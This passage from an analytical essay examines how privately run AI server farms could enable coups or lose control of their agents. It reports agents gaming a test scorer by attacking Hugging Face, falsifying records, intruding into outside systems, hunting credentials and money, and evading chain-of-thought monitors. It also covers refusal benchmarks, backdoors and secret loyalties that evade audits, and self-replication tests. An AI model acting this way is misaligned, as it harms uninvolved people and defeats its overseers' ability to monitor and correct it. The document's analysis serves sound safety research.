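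All three risk factors also depend on AI that surpasses top human experts in the skills a coup requires. The agents of late 2026 still needed too much human help to run a ministry, although the attack on Hugging Face showed that they were already capable hackers.

### Where the physical force would come from

A server farm cannot arrest a president. Its owner would need soldiers or weapons, or the help of people who have them.

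Forethought suggests that AI could develop autonomous weapons without human workers who might report the project. But buying materials and running a factory would still be much harder to hide than a rack of chips in a rented room. The plotters could instead hack into robots and drones that the army already uses, but this would work only if the army relied on those machines too heavily to respond without them.

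Davidson told AXRP that a coup could succeed if only 10 per cent of military AI systems were secretly loyal to the plotters and the other 90 per cent did nothing during the crisis. He also pointed out that American soldiers are strongly loyal to the Constitution, whereas current law might allow military robots to be programmed to follow the president's instructions.

A private owner may be most dangerous as the ally of a politician who already commands the police and the army. A president attempting an executive coup needs to produce propaganda, plan political strategy and find legal weaknesses in the constitution. Advanced AI could help with all of these tasks, and a company could supply it without owning any robots.

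As of late 2026, the second premise is partly true of the desk work in a coup but false of the soldiers.

### Whether AI models refuse to help

Soldiers and officials can refuse orders, and developers can train their models to do the same. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. It tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself" (quoted in the law review essay *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*).

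If Claude always followed this rule, Anthropic's leaders could not use Claude to seize power. But Anthropic can rewrite Claude's constitution and train a new model on it. thezvi points out in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that the document does not specify who is in charge of changes or who has to approve them.

Experiments suggest that refusals are also unreliable in practice. For *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) wrote 576 requests in which a user wants to gain power, reduce someone else's, or take power from someone. They sent each request once to 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Another AI model judged the replies, counting them as refusals only if they contained no significant help.

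On average, the models refused 23.6 per cent of requests to take power from someone. They refused 13.8 per cent when the victim was an individual and 41.3 per cent when it was a whole society, so they still gave some help with almost six in ten requests of the second kind. Across all types of request, including control requests unrelated to power, the most compliant model refused about 1 per cent and the least compliant about 35 per cent.

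These results do not mean that most models would help with a coup. The requests did not specify any method, legal or illegal, and a person can take power from someone innocently, for example by winning a promotion. The models might also have answered differently with their reasoning switched on.

Martorell and colleagues also found that the odds of a model refusing to help with a power grab roughly doubled when the user claimed to be an AI agent. This could slow a plot on a farm where agents give each other orders, but the owner could tell the agents not to mention that they are AI.

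In March 2026, Andrew Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five leading models on requests closer to a real seizure of power. Its 138 scenarios included using facial recognition to identify protest organisers and hiding an AI model's safety problems from inspectors. When asked directly, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every request and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80 per cent.

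The differences almost disappeared when Hall presented the requests as routine programming. He gave the models code that clearly served an authoritarian purpose and asked for a small change, and all five complied nearly every time. GPT-5.4, for example, fixed a bug in a social credit database. AI models scored the answers, and Hall had not yet checked a sample of the scores against human judgments.

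The programming result matters most for a server farm, because much of the work on a large project would be programming. An owner who divided a surveillance system into a thousand small programming tasks might never have to tell any agent what the system was for.

Developers can train models to do better. Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, reports that Anthropic now uses his scenarios to train and test its models, and that Claude Opus 4.8 improved on them. However, a good score means less once a model has trained on the test. Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax*, a post on a personal website, reports that in a later run with 20 models, Claude Fable 5 refused 91 per cent of requests and Llama 4 Maverick refused none. Anyone can download Llama 4 Maverick, though the post says it can barely code.

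Hall warns that tests like his cannot show what an insider could do. The head of an AI company might have a private version of a model with the refusals trained out, and testing the public version would not reveal it. An owner who has downloaded a model's weights can retrain it in the same way.

On a large server farm, the manager of an AI that refuses a task may also be an AI. *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management* (Brazilek, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) tested how models act as managers when a subordinate model refuses. The results differed clearly by developer, and Anthropic's models neither threatened the subordinate nor falsely claimed success. An owner who wanted obedience could choose a manager model more willing to coerce its subordinates.

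Training models to refuse more often could also backfire. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) found that models routinely refuse to help people evade rules, even when an illegitimate authority imposed them. Philosophy of Computing's *Blind Refusal* (2026) describes a follow-up study in which users wanted to evade authoritarian measures like those in Hall's scenarios, and the models again deferred too much to authority. After a successful coup, models like these could be more useful to the new ruler than to the people resisting.

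### Whether auditors can find a planted loyalty

A model with a secret loyalty could refuse to help anyone but the person it served, so it might do very well on tests that check whether it refuses.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, compare secret loyalties with a simpler kind of tampering called a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when it encounters a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Backdoors are already feasible. In one experiment they cite, 250 malicious documents were enough to plant one in models with up to 13 billion weights. A sophisticated secret loyalty would not need a trigger, because the model would look for ways to help its master in any situation. Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the intelligence and awareness of their circumstances to do this, but may gain both soon.

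Lamerton and Roger (2026) built something between the two in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They took versions of the open-weight model Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights and trained each on about 60,000 invented conversations. In some, the model encouraged a user with extreme views to act on them when doing so would benefit a certain politician. The model refused in conversations where the user did not hold such views or the views favoured a different politician.

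After training, the models showed the loyalty in about 70 per cent of new conversations that should have triggered it. The rate was at most 2.5 per cent when the user's views did not fit, and at most 1 per cent when the conversation involved a different politician. In ordinary conversations, the models behaved almost exactly as they had before training.

Lamerton and Roger then tried to expose the loyalty with five techniques, making 30 attempts with each. The techniques included asking the model about it directly and writing the start of a reply for the model to finish. Auditors who knew only that a model could have a secret loyalty never found it, and neither did auditors who also knew which views would set it off. When the auditors knew which politician the model served, the best technique succeeded in only 17 per cent of attempts. Petri, an automated auditing program, could not reliably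 tell the altered models from the originals without being given the politician's name.

Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had an AI monitor rate 100 randomly chosen conversations from each dataset. It identified harmful ones even when they made up only about 3 per cent of the total, though it raised more false alarms as that share fell. At 3 per cent, a sample of 100 would contain about three harmful conversations on average, and about one sample in twenty would contain none.

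The experiment used small models with a crude loyalty, and the auditors did not examine the models' internal workings, which might have revealed more. The result is still a reason to be wary of audits that consist only of talking to a model. Auditors would do better to examine the training data, but a chief executive who planted a loyalty could also decide which data they saw.

### Staff who report a plot

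Employees may notice a plot that auditors miss. On the assumptions used earlier, a farm of 10,000 H100s would need about 180 people to help its 4,300 agents. If each person had an independent 1 per cent chance of recognising and reporting a plot, the chance that at least one would do so would be 84 per cent. If more reliable agents reduced the staff to four, that chance would fall to 4 per cent.

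The 1 per cent chance is only an illustration, and the real chance may be much smaller for employees who see only harmless fragments of the work or are too frightened to report what they see. But the comparison supports Forethought's point that replacing employees removes potential witnesses as well as people who might refuse, so an owner who could do without human help would have hardly anyone left to raise the alarm.

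### Rivals with equal AI

No company has close to a monopoly on AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had access to about 8.5 per cent of the world's total, more than any other leading developer. A farm of 50,000 H100s would have had 0.25 per cent. Anyone who tried to seize power would face governments and companies with far more computing power and, in most cases, equally good models.

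Forethought agrees that the danger is much greater if one project is far ahead, but argues that a small lead could grow quickly. If AI became better than people at AI research, the leading company could use it to improve its models much faster than its rivals could. The rivals would then have plenty of chips but inferior AI.

Equally capable AI also helps only if somebody uses it for defence. Rivals may not know about the plot, and their AI agents cannot protect a ministry's network unless the ministry gives them access. Forethought therefore recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and developers share their most capable systems with several independent groups. Sharing makes it harder for one group to get ahead, but gives more people the means to carry out a cyberattack.

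### Cutting off the power

A government could also shut down a server farm by cutting off its electricity. A farm that draws a gigawatt is impossible to hide, and the police could disconnect it within hours of deciding to.

The United States has already acted quickly against a model. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and the model was suspended on 12 June under US export-control requirements. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the restrictions ended and that OpenAI was working with the government on "a repeatable process for future model releases".

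Taking a publicly available model off the market is easier than stopping a company from secretly misusing one in its own building. Officials would first have to learn about the plot. Some sites have their own gas power plants, so cutting grid power might not shut them down, and the police might have to go inside. If the owner had copied the model's weights to another farm, shutting down the first would not be enough.

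Any delay in disconnecting the server farm would also help the plotters, because 4,300 agents work as many hours in one day as 57 American employees do in a year. Officials might hesitate to disconnect a farm that hospitals or government offices also relied on.

A company acting alone would probably still lose to a competent national government. The fourth premise is much more plausible when the head of state is part of the plot, because the people who could cut off the electricity would take orders from one of the plotters.

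### Whether anyone would try

Most owners of large server farms would probably never attempt a coup. They are already rich, and they could lose their companies and their freedom if it failed.

However, the fifth premise requires only one exception. Forethought also suggests that leaders might consider seizing power only when they see a clear opportunity, so an owner's good behaviour before then would be weak evidence of how they would act afterwards. In an executive coup, a leader can take many small steps, each with a plausible excuse, without ever planning to become a dictator.

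If the opportunity to seize power makes people want to seize it, safeguards can prevent attempts as well as defeat them. Forethought argues that even very powerful people have reason to support safeguards now, because none of them can be sure who would win a struggle for power.

### Cyberattacks and mass persuasion

An owner could do a lot of harm without trying to take over a country. Extortion, for example, requires no soldiers or officials. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and a farm of 10,000 H100s could run six times as many. Its owner could attack hundreds of hospitals at once and demand money from each. Some hospitals would have good defences, but the owner could still profit from the others. An attack on communications during a political crisis could also help somebody else's coup.

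The same farm could mass-produce propaganda. At 30 tokens a second, an agent takes ten seconds to write a message of about 200 words, so 4,300 agents could write about 37 million messages a day, roughly one for every person in Poland. Delivering the messages would be harder, because the owner would need vast numbers of accounts or phone numbers, and social media companies would block many of the accounts. Most people would ignore the messages that arrived.

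Whether a model will write such messages depends on the developer. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asked models to persuade people on harmful topics, including radicalisation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, without any attempt to bypass its safeguards. Political propaganda would be harder for any developer to prevent, because each message might express an ordinary opinion.

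AI companies can also gain political influence legally. Schneier and Sanders note that political groups linked to Anthropic and OpenAI spent millions of dollars on opposite sides of a New York congressional primary. They also describe how officials in Saline, a Michigan township of 3,000 people, voted against a data centre that OpenAI and Oracle supported. The developers sued the township and forced a settlement that let them build it. Schneier and Sanders propose public financing of election campaigns and a tax on AI computing.

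Unlike a coup, this sort of influence leaves voters able to change course at the next election. But it could weaken the rules that would help expose a coup.

### What the 272 experts estimated

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of 272 experts about 24 risks from AI. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. For each risk in their field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that AI might cause by September 2030, from negligible to catastrophic.

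The table shows the average probability that the experts gave to the catastrophic level, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Risk | If current practices continue | With practical, cost-effective safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
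| Governance failure | About 14% | At least 5% |

The figure for governance failure is approximate because Saeri and colleagues give a joint range of 14 to 17 per cent for this risk and for competition. They define governance failure as rules and oversight that do not keep pace with AI.

The 18 per cent for power centralisation covers catastrophic harm from any concentration of power and resources that AI causes, including greater inequality, so it is not the probability of a coup. Harm counts as catastrophic if it causes more than a million deaths, losses of over $100 billion, or damage on a similar scale, such as the global collapse of democracy. The breakdown of democratic institutions and an "authoritarian takeover" fall one level lower, under "severe". A successful coup in one country might therefore not count towards the 18 per cent, although a monopoly that caused losses of over $100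 billion could.

The estimates may also be too high. Only 80 of the experts claimed expertise in power centralisation, and people who specialise in a risk may be unusually worried about it. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which specialists rated extreme outcomes as much more likely than forecasters with accurate records did. The experts gave all 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content, at least a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even with safeguards.

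The ranking of the risks is probably more reliable than the percentages. When all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, 23.5 per cent included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 per cent. They thought governments and the developers of general-purpose AI were most responsible for dealing with the risks. They assigned comparatively little responsibility to the companies that supply computing power and data, although a company that owns the chips can disconnect them.

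## The second danger: the system acts against its operators' wishes

An owner who has no wish to seize power can still lose control of an AI system. The agents might pursue something that nobody asked for, using the same chips, passwords and money that let them do useful work. The argument that this could end in catastrophe has five premises:

1. The system pursues something its operators did not intend.
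2. It can use the chips it runs on, or reach others.
3. Too few people are in a position to notice.
4. Those who notice cannot or will not stop it.
5. The harm spreads before anyone outside can act.

The catastrophe happens only if all of these conditions are true. But several of them tend to be true together, because a farm with too few people to notice a problem usually also has too few to deal with it.

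### What a private farm adds to each premise

The first premise can hold on any farm. Training may reward a model for something slightly different from what its developers wanted, or an instruction may leave out a limit that a human employee would take for granted. A private owner can make both problems more likely by retraining a downloaded model and deploying it without testing.

Spare chips matter most to the second premise. A strong model cannot run on an ordinary office computer, so an agent that broke into a thousand of them could not easily run more copies of itself on them. The farm has the right chips, the software and the weights in one place. If a tenth of the twelve firms' 120,000 H100s were idle, agents could use them to start about 5,000 more copies of a model like DeepSeek R1.

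The third premise is more likely to hold on a private farm because the owner decides how many people to employ, and no customers or evaluators see what the agents do.

The owners' financial incentives make the fourth premise more likely. At $1.55 per chip-hour, stopping the twelve firms' farm wastes $186,000 of computing time an hour. Suppose an alarm has a 1 per cent chance of being real and takes ten hours to check. Stopping the farm for those ten hours costs $1.86 million, so on average it saves the owners money only if a real problem would cost them more than $186 million. That figure includes harm to other people only to the extent that the owners expect to pay for it. Lawsuits could make them expect to pay, but only if victims know whom to sue. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that AI companies now face several lawsuits over loss of control.

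In a pooled farm, it may also be unclear who should stop the system. The firm that wrote the instructions, the operator and the owners of the chips can each assume that another will do it.

Finally, AI laws in the United States do not require a private owner who has only downloaded a model to report an incident, which makes it harder for outsiders to act in time.

### A weekend on the twelve firms' farm

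Suppose that on a Friday evening 30,000 agents are running on the twelve firms' farm, which has room for about 52,000. The three administrators work in shifts, and any firm may borrow idle chips through a shared account. One firm, a freight company, tells 2,000 agents to cut its delivery costs by 15 per cent before Monday, and a program scores their plans. An error in the data makes this target impossible, and the agents have no way to give up.

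| Time | What happens | Who could have acted |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 18:00 | The freight company's manager starts the agents and goes home | The manager, by trying the task with ten agents first |
| 20:00 | The agents start 6,000 more copies on idle chips to try more plans | The night administrator, who sees the load rise but knows that borrowing is allowed |
| 23:00 | Some agents enter a rival carrier's booking system, and an AI monitor raises an alarm | A reviewer, if anyone picked this alarm out of the 2,200 that hour |
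| Saturday, 03:00 | The agents change the rival's bookings to free space for their own company's goods | The rival's night staff, if they checked the changes |
| 07:00 | The rival shuts its booking system and calls the police | The police, if they knew where the agents were running |
| 10:00 | The day administrator finds the alarm and stops the original 2,000 agents | The same administrator, by also closing the shared account, which would stop other firms' work |
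| 14:00 | The operator asks the firms to vote on stopping the whole farm, and four reply | Any seven firms |
| 21:00 | The remaining agents enter two more carriers' systems | The operator, by warning other carriers that afternoon |
| Sunday, 09:00 | The seventh firm votes yes, and an administrator stops the farm | |
| Monday, 11:00 | An accountant finds a bill for 16 chips that the agents rented elsewhere, and the rental provider stops the last seven copies | The rental provider, by asking on Saturday who the customer was |

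The number of alarms is based on the same assumptions as before: each agent takes one action a minute, and the monitor is wrong about one action in 1,000.

By Sunday morning, the freight company's agents have worked about 254,000 hours, equivalent to a year's work by 140 American employees. None of this required the firms to break their own rules. The manager could have prevented it most easily, but a rule requiring a person to approve any large loan of idle chips would also have limited it. If any one firm had been able to stop the farm for a few hours, as suggested earlier, the shutdown might have come on Saturday afternoon, 19 hours sooner.

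Responsibility would be hard to assign afterwards, because the freight company chose the target, the operator ran the farm, the other eleven firms owned most of the chips, and the developer that trained the model may never have heard of any of them.

This weekend would be expensive but not catastrophic. It would have been much worse if the agents had changed a hospital's drug orders, or if far more than seven copies had been running elsewhere when the farm stopped.

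### What the agents in real incidents seemed to want

The first premise can be true even if agents don't want power or survival. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Many had impossible tasks, because the software flaw they were supposed to use did not allow a break-in, so they looked for a general way to get a passing score. They could already have cheated successfully, but they thought the scorer would check how they had done it, which OpenAI had never set it up to do.

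The agents had a narrow aim but organised themselves around it on a large scale. One agent handed out about a tenth of the assignments on the message board while it was active. Others risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. According to the investigators, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because it would help the shared research and because they generally tended to help their "peers".

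In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' written reasoning about altering their records was always about fooling the automatic scorer, never about fooling people. This is only partly reassuring, because a false record meant for the scorer can also mislead a human reviewer.

In a later assessment of intrusions by four of its own models, Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about their aims. Each copy worked alone, and the company found no sign that any of them had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what it did. One of the models was an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic did not discover its January 2026 intrusion until August.

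Anthropic did find recklessness and biased reasoning. The models kept trying to finish the task even when this could cause harm, and they interpreted evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. Claude Mythos 5, for example, repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. It tried to use credentials for payment companies and to find cryptocurrency so that it could buy the phone number it needed to register an email address. An AI system can therefore look for money even if its only aim is to finish its task.

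Anthropic tested how much the simulation mattered by restarting Mythos 5 from points in the record and changing the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model had stopped its attack during the original incident once it realised that its target was real. But when Anthropic reran that moment, the model usually carried on, so its restraint may have been luck.

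Anthropic had at first blamed the incidents mainly on a faulty test setup. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, it wrote to Congress that they were not evidence of "misaligned goals", but later backed away from the letter. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote. A private owner who reads the logs after an incident could easily make the same mistake, and has a reason to, because the AI's explanation may be convenient.

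These cases support a modest form of the first premise. Some models, given an impossible task and the means to attack, will harm strangers while trying to complete it. The cases do not show that any model has a lasting plan against its operators. More worrying reports come from inside the companies, but outsiders cannot yet check them. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* summarises an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources. The Axios article claims that some unreleased models hid how they reached their answers or gave misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them.

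### Whether a system could spread to other computers

In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI models, published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public overview of two years of testing (UK government, *Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, 2025). One group of tests covers a simplified form of self-replication, in which an AI system copies itself from one set of computers to another without human help. The best models' success rate on these tests rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years.

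These tests measure separate skills, such as obtaining computing power or passing an identity check, in a closed environment. In RepliBench, a set of such tests, UK AISI used simulated versions of cloud companies and payment services where it could. It designed the tests to support claims that a model cannot replicate by itself. A model that fails at least one of the component tasks probably cannot, but a model that can do all of them might still fail to combine them.

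If spreading to a new site took five steps and a model had a 60 per cent chance of completing each, the model would succeed in about 8 per cent of attempts. With 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 98 per cent. In practice, the chance would be lower, because copies of one model would tend to fail at the same step and somebody might notice the repeated failures.

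A model that can replicate itself won't necessarily try to. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of the report, notes that AISI had no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate.

A system trying to gain more computing power would still find it most easily on its own farm. An owner who leaves thousands of chips idle and lets agents start new copies removes most of the difficulty that the AISI tests measure. The evidence therefore supports the second premise much better for chips on the farm than for chips elsewhere.

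### What the developers' risk ratings cover

Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing how they tested it and what they found. Anthropic's cards rate the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means a model acting on aims that its developers did not intend. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still referred to a "very low" rating for Fable 5. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised the rating to "low", explaining that the recent incidents had made it less certain. It gave the same rating to Opus 5.5 in its *System Card* (2026) of 22 September and to Mythos 5.2 in November.

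The rating got worse while the models' measured behaviour improved. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed environment for running programs. In most scenarios, a model could complete the task only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent.

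This is a large improvement if the models would behave the same way outside a test. But Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted twin, Fable 5.2, also expressed suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Some of the improvement could come from the models behaving better when they suspect a test, and the published percentages don't show how much.

OpenAI has a similar problem. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the company's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor and, in some tests, was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring. Anthropic found that a model's biased reasoning can also mislead this kind of monitoring. When it ran new monitors on the old incidents, those that relied on the model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 intrusion because the reasoning led them to classify the targets as simulated. Other monitors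 that block dangerous actions as they happen caught it reliably.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its "low" rating on the argument that the company's models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm if the company were wrong. Anthropic is least confident about the safeguards. If a model were misaligned in every situation without anyone knowing, it thinks they would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The report also lists ways the whole assessment could fail. For example, models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and their abilities or inclinations may change suddenly as they grow.

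Outside reviewers have broadly agreed with the rating, though on limited evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their review "relatively lightweight". The three METR researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR had far more data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers a related danger, that AI speeds up AI research faster than people can manage. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

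Even if the rating is accurate for Anthropic, a private owner cannot rely on it. The rating applies to particular Claude models and depends partly on Anthropic's monitoring, sandboxes and protection of the weights. An owner with ten engineers who runs a retrained open-weight model has a different model and few of those safeguards.

### Containment, narrow aims and the power switch

People contained every incident so far before it did catastrophic damage, which is some evidence that the fifth premise is false for the models of 2026. But in the Hugging Face attack, activity had already fallen sharply by the time the company cut off the agents on 13 July. A large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified, had stopped running around the start of the previous day. The investigators do not know why. Hugging Face protected itself well, but after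 it shut the agents out, it could not stop them from continuing to compromise OpenAI's own systems.

One of the investigators, giving a personal opinion on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That may be too pessimistic, since several more incidents came to light in the following months, giving the companies further warnings without a catastrophe. However, more incidents will not help an owner who never looks for them.

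A better reason for optimism is that the agents' aims were narrow. An agent whose only goal is to pass a test has no reason to continue once the test ends, and it gains nothing from seizing an electricity grid. But these aims were narrow because the assignment was narrow, and an owner might instead tell agents to increase trading profits or win market share. Those goals have no end point, and more money and computing power would nearly always help achieve them. Wijk and colleagues also did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, because OpenAI and the investigators had agreed to leave that question out.

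An owner can help by making it easy for agents to stop. The early version of Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it had tried and failed to abandon its task. A button that lets an agent report a task as impossible would take little effort to add, and it might have ended the invented incident on Friday night.

The strongest objection is that people can cut the power, since the AI agents on a farm run on chips that need electricity. This objection is stronger here than against a plot to take over a country, because a farm's owner normally wants to stop out-of-control agents as much as the police do. There is no publicly known case of a system preventing its owner from shutting down a building.

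Even so, somebody has to decide to cut the power, and the twelve firms took until Sunday morning. Programs that the agents have placed on other people's computers may keep running afterwards, and so may any copies on rented chips. Wijk and colleagues found that some of OpenAI's agents had left behind programs that sent information to the message board after the agents had finished. These programs were simple and could not plan, so a shutdown would still have removed most of the danger.

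Operators' ability to cut the power therefore makes a permanent loss of control unlikely for now, provided that a system cannot easily find suitable chips elsewhere. It is much more plausible that a system would do serious harm in the hours or days before anyone cuts the power, which is long enough to attack hospitals or payment systems. The power switch would become a weaker safeguard if systems got better at spreading to other machines. This would weaken it more than any other change, so the results of self-replication tests deserve close attention.

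### How the two dangers affect each other

An owner who wants to misuse a system has good reason to get rid of the people and records that could expose the plan. The owner might replace staff who ask questions, keep logs that nobody else can read, and retrain the model until it stops refusing. These steps also make it harder to notice or correct a system that acts against the owner. For example, if the farm's four employees have learned not to report anything strange, they may not tell the owner that the agents are reading the owner's email.

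Secret loyalties carry a similar risk. To build one, the owner has to train a model to deceive auditors on somebody's behalf. If the training goes slightly wrong, the model could deceive them for some other purpose, and the owner has already made sure that the auditors will not catch it.

Some measures reduce one danger and increase the other. Training a model to always obey its operators makes it less likely to pursue its own aims, but also makes it more useful to an owner planning a coup. Training it to refuse illegitimate orders makes it less useful for a coup, but it may misjudge a legitimate order and refuse that too. Developers can ease this conflict by teaching a model that it may decline a task but must never resist being stopped or switched off. The model could then refuse to help its owner without preventing people from controlling it. Because the owner could still retrain the model,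 this rule is a less reliable safeguard against misuse by the owner than against the model resisting control.

Forethought recommends spreading the most capable models among several groups, which makes it harder for any one group to dominate. But every additional farm needs its own competent staff, and control may fail first at the least careful one. Keeping the models in one well-run facility makes the system easier to watch but gives the facility's managers more power.

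The conflict over secrecy is the hardest of these to settle. Tight security stops thieves from copying the weights and a system from sending them out, but it also hides what the owner is doing. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios, according to IBTimes UK.

Sam McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions to METR's November review partly on safety grounds. In a statement that ETV Bharat published, he argued that revealing what was speeding up the company's research could help others go faster and so increase the risks METR was worried about. An owner with something to hide could make the same argument, and a reader outside the company could not tell whether it was made honestly.

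To learn whether a farm is under control, outsiders need to know who gives the agents instructions, what the monitors have caught and who can shut the farm down. An owner could show this to a few evaluators inside the building, and leave them free to publish their conclusions, without revealing the weights, the research methods or anything else useful to a thief or a competitor.
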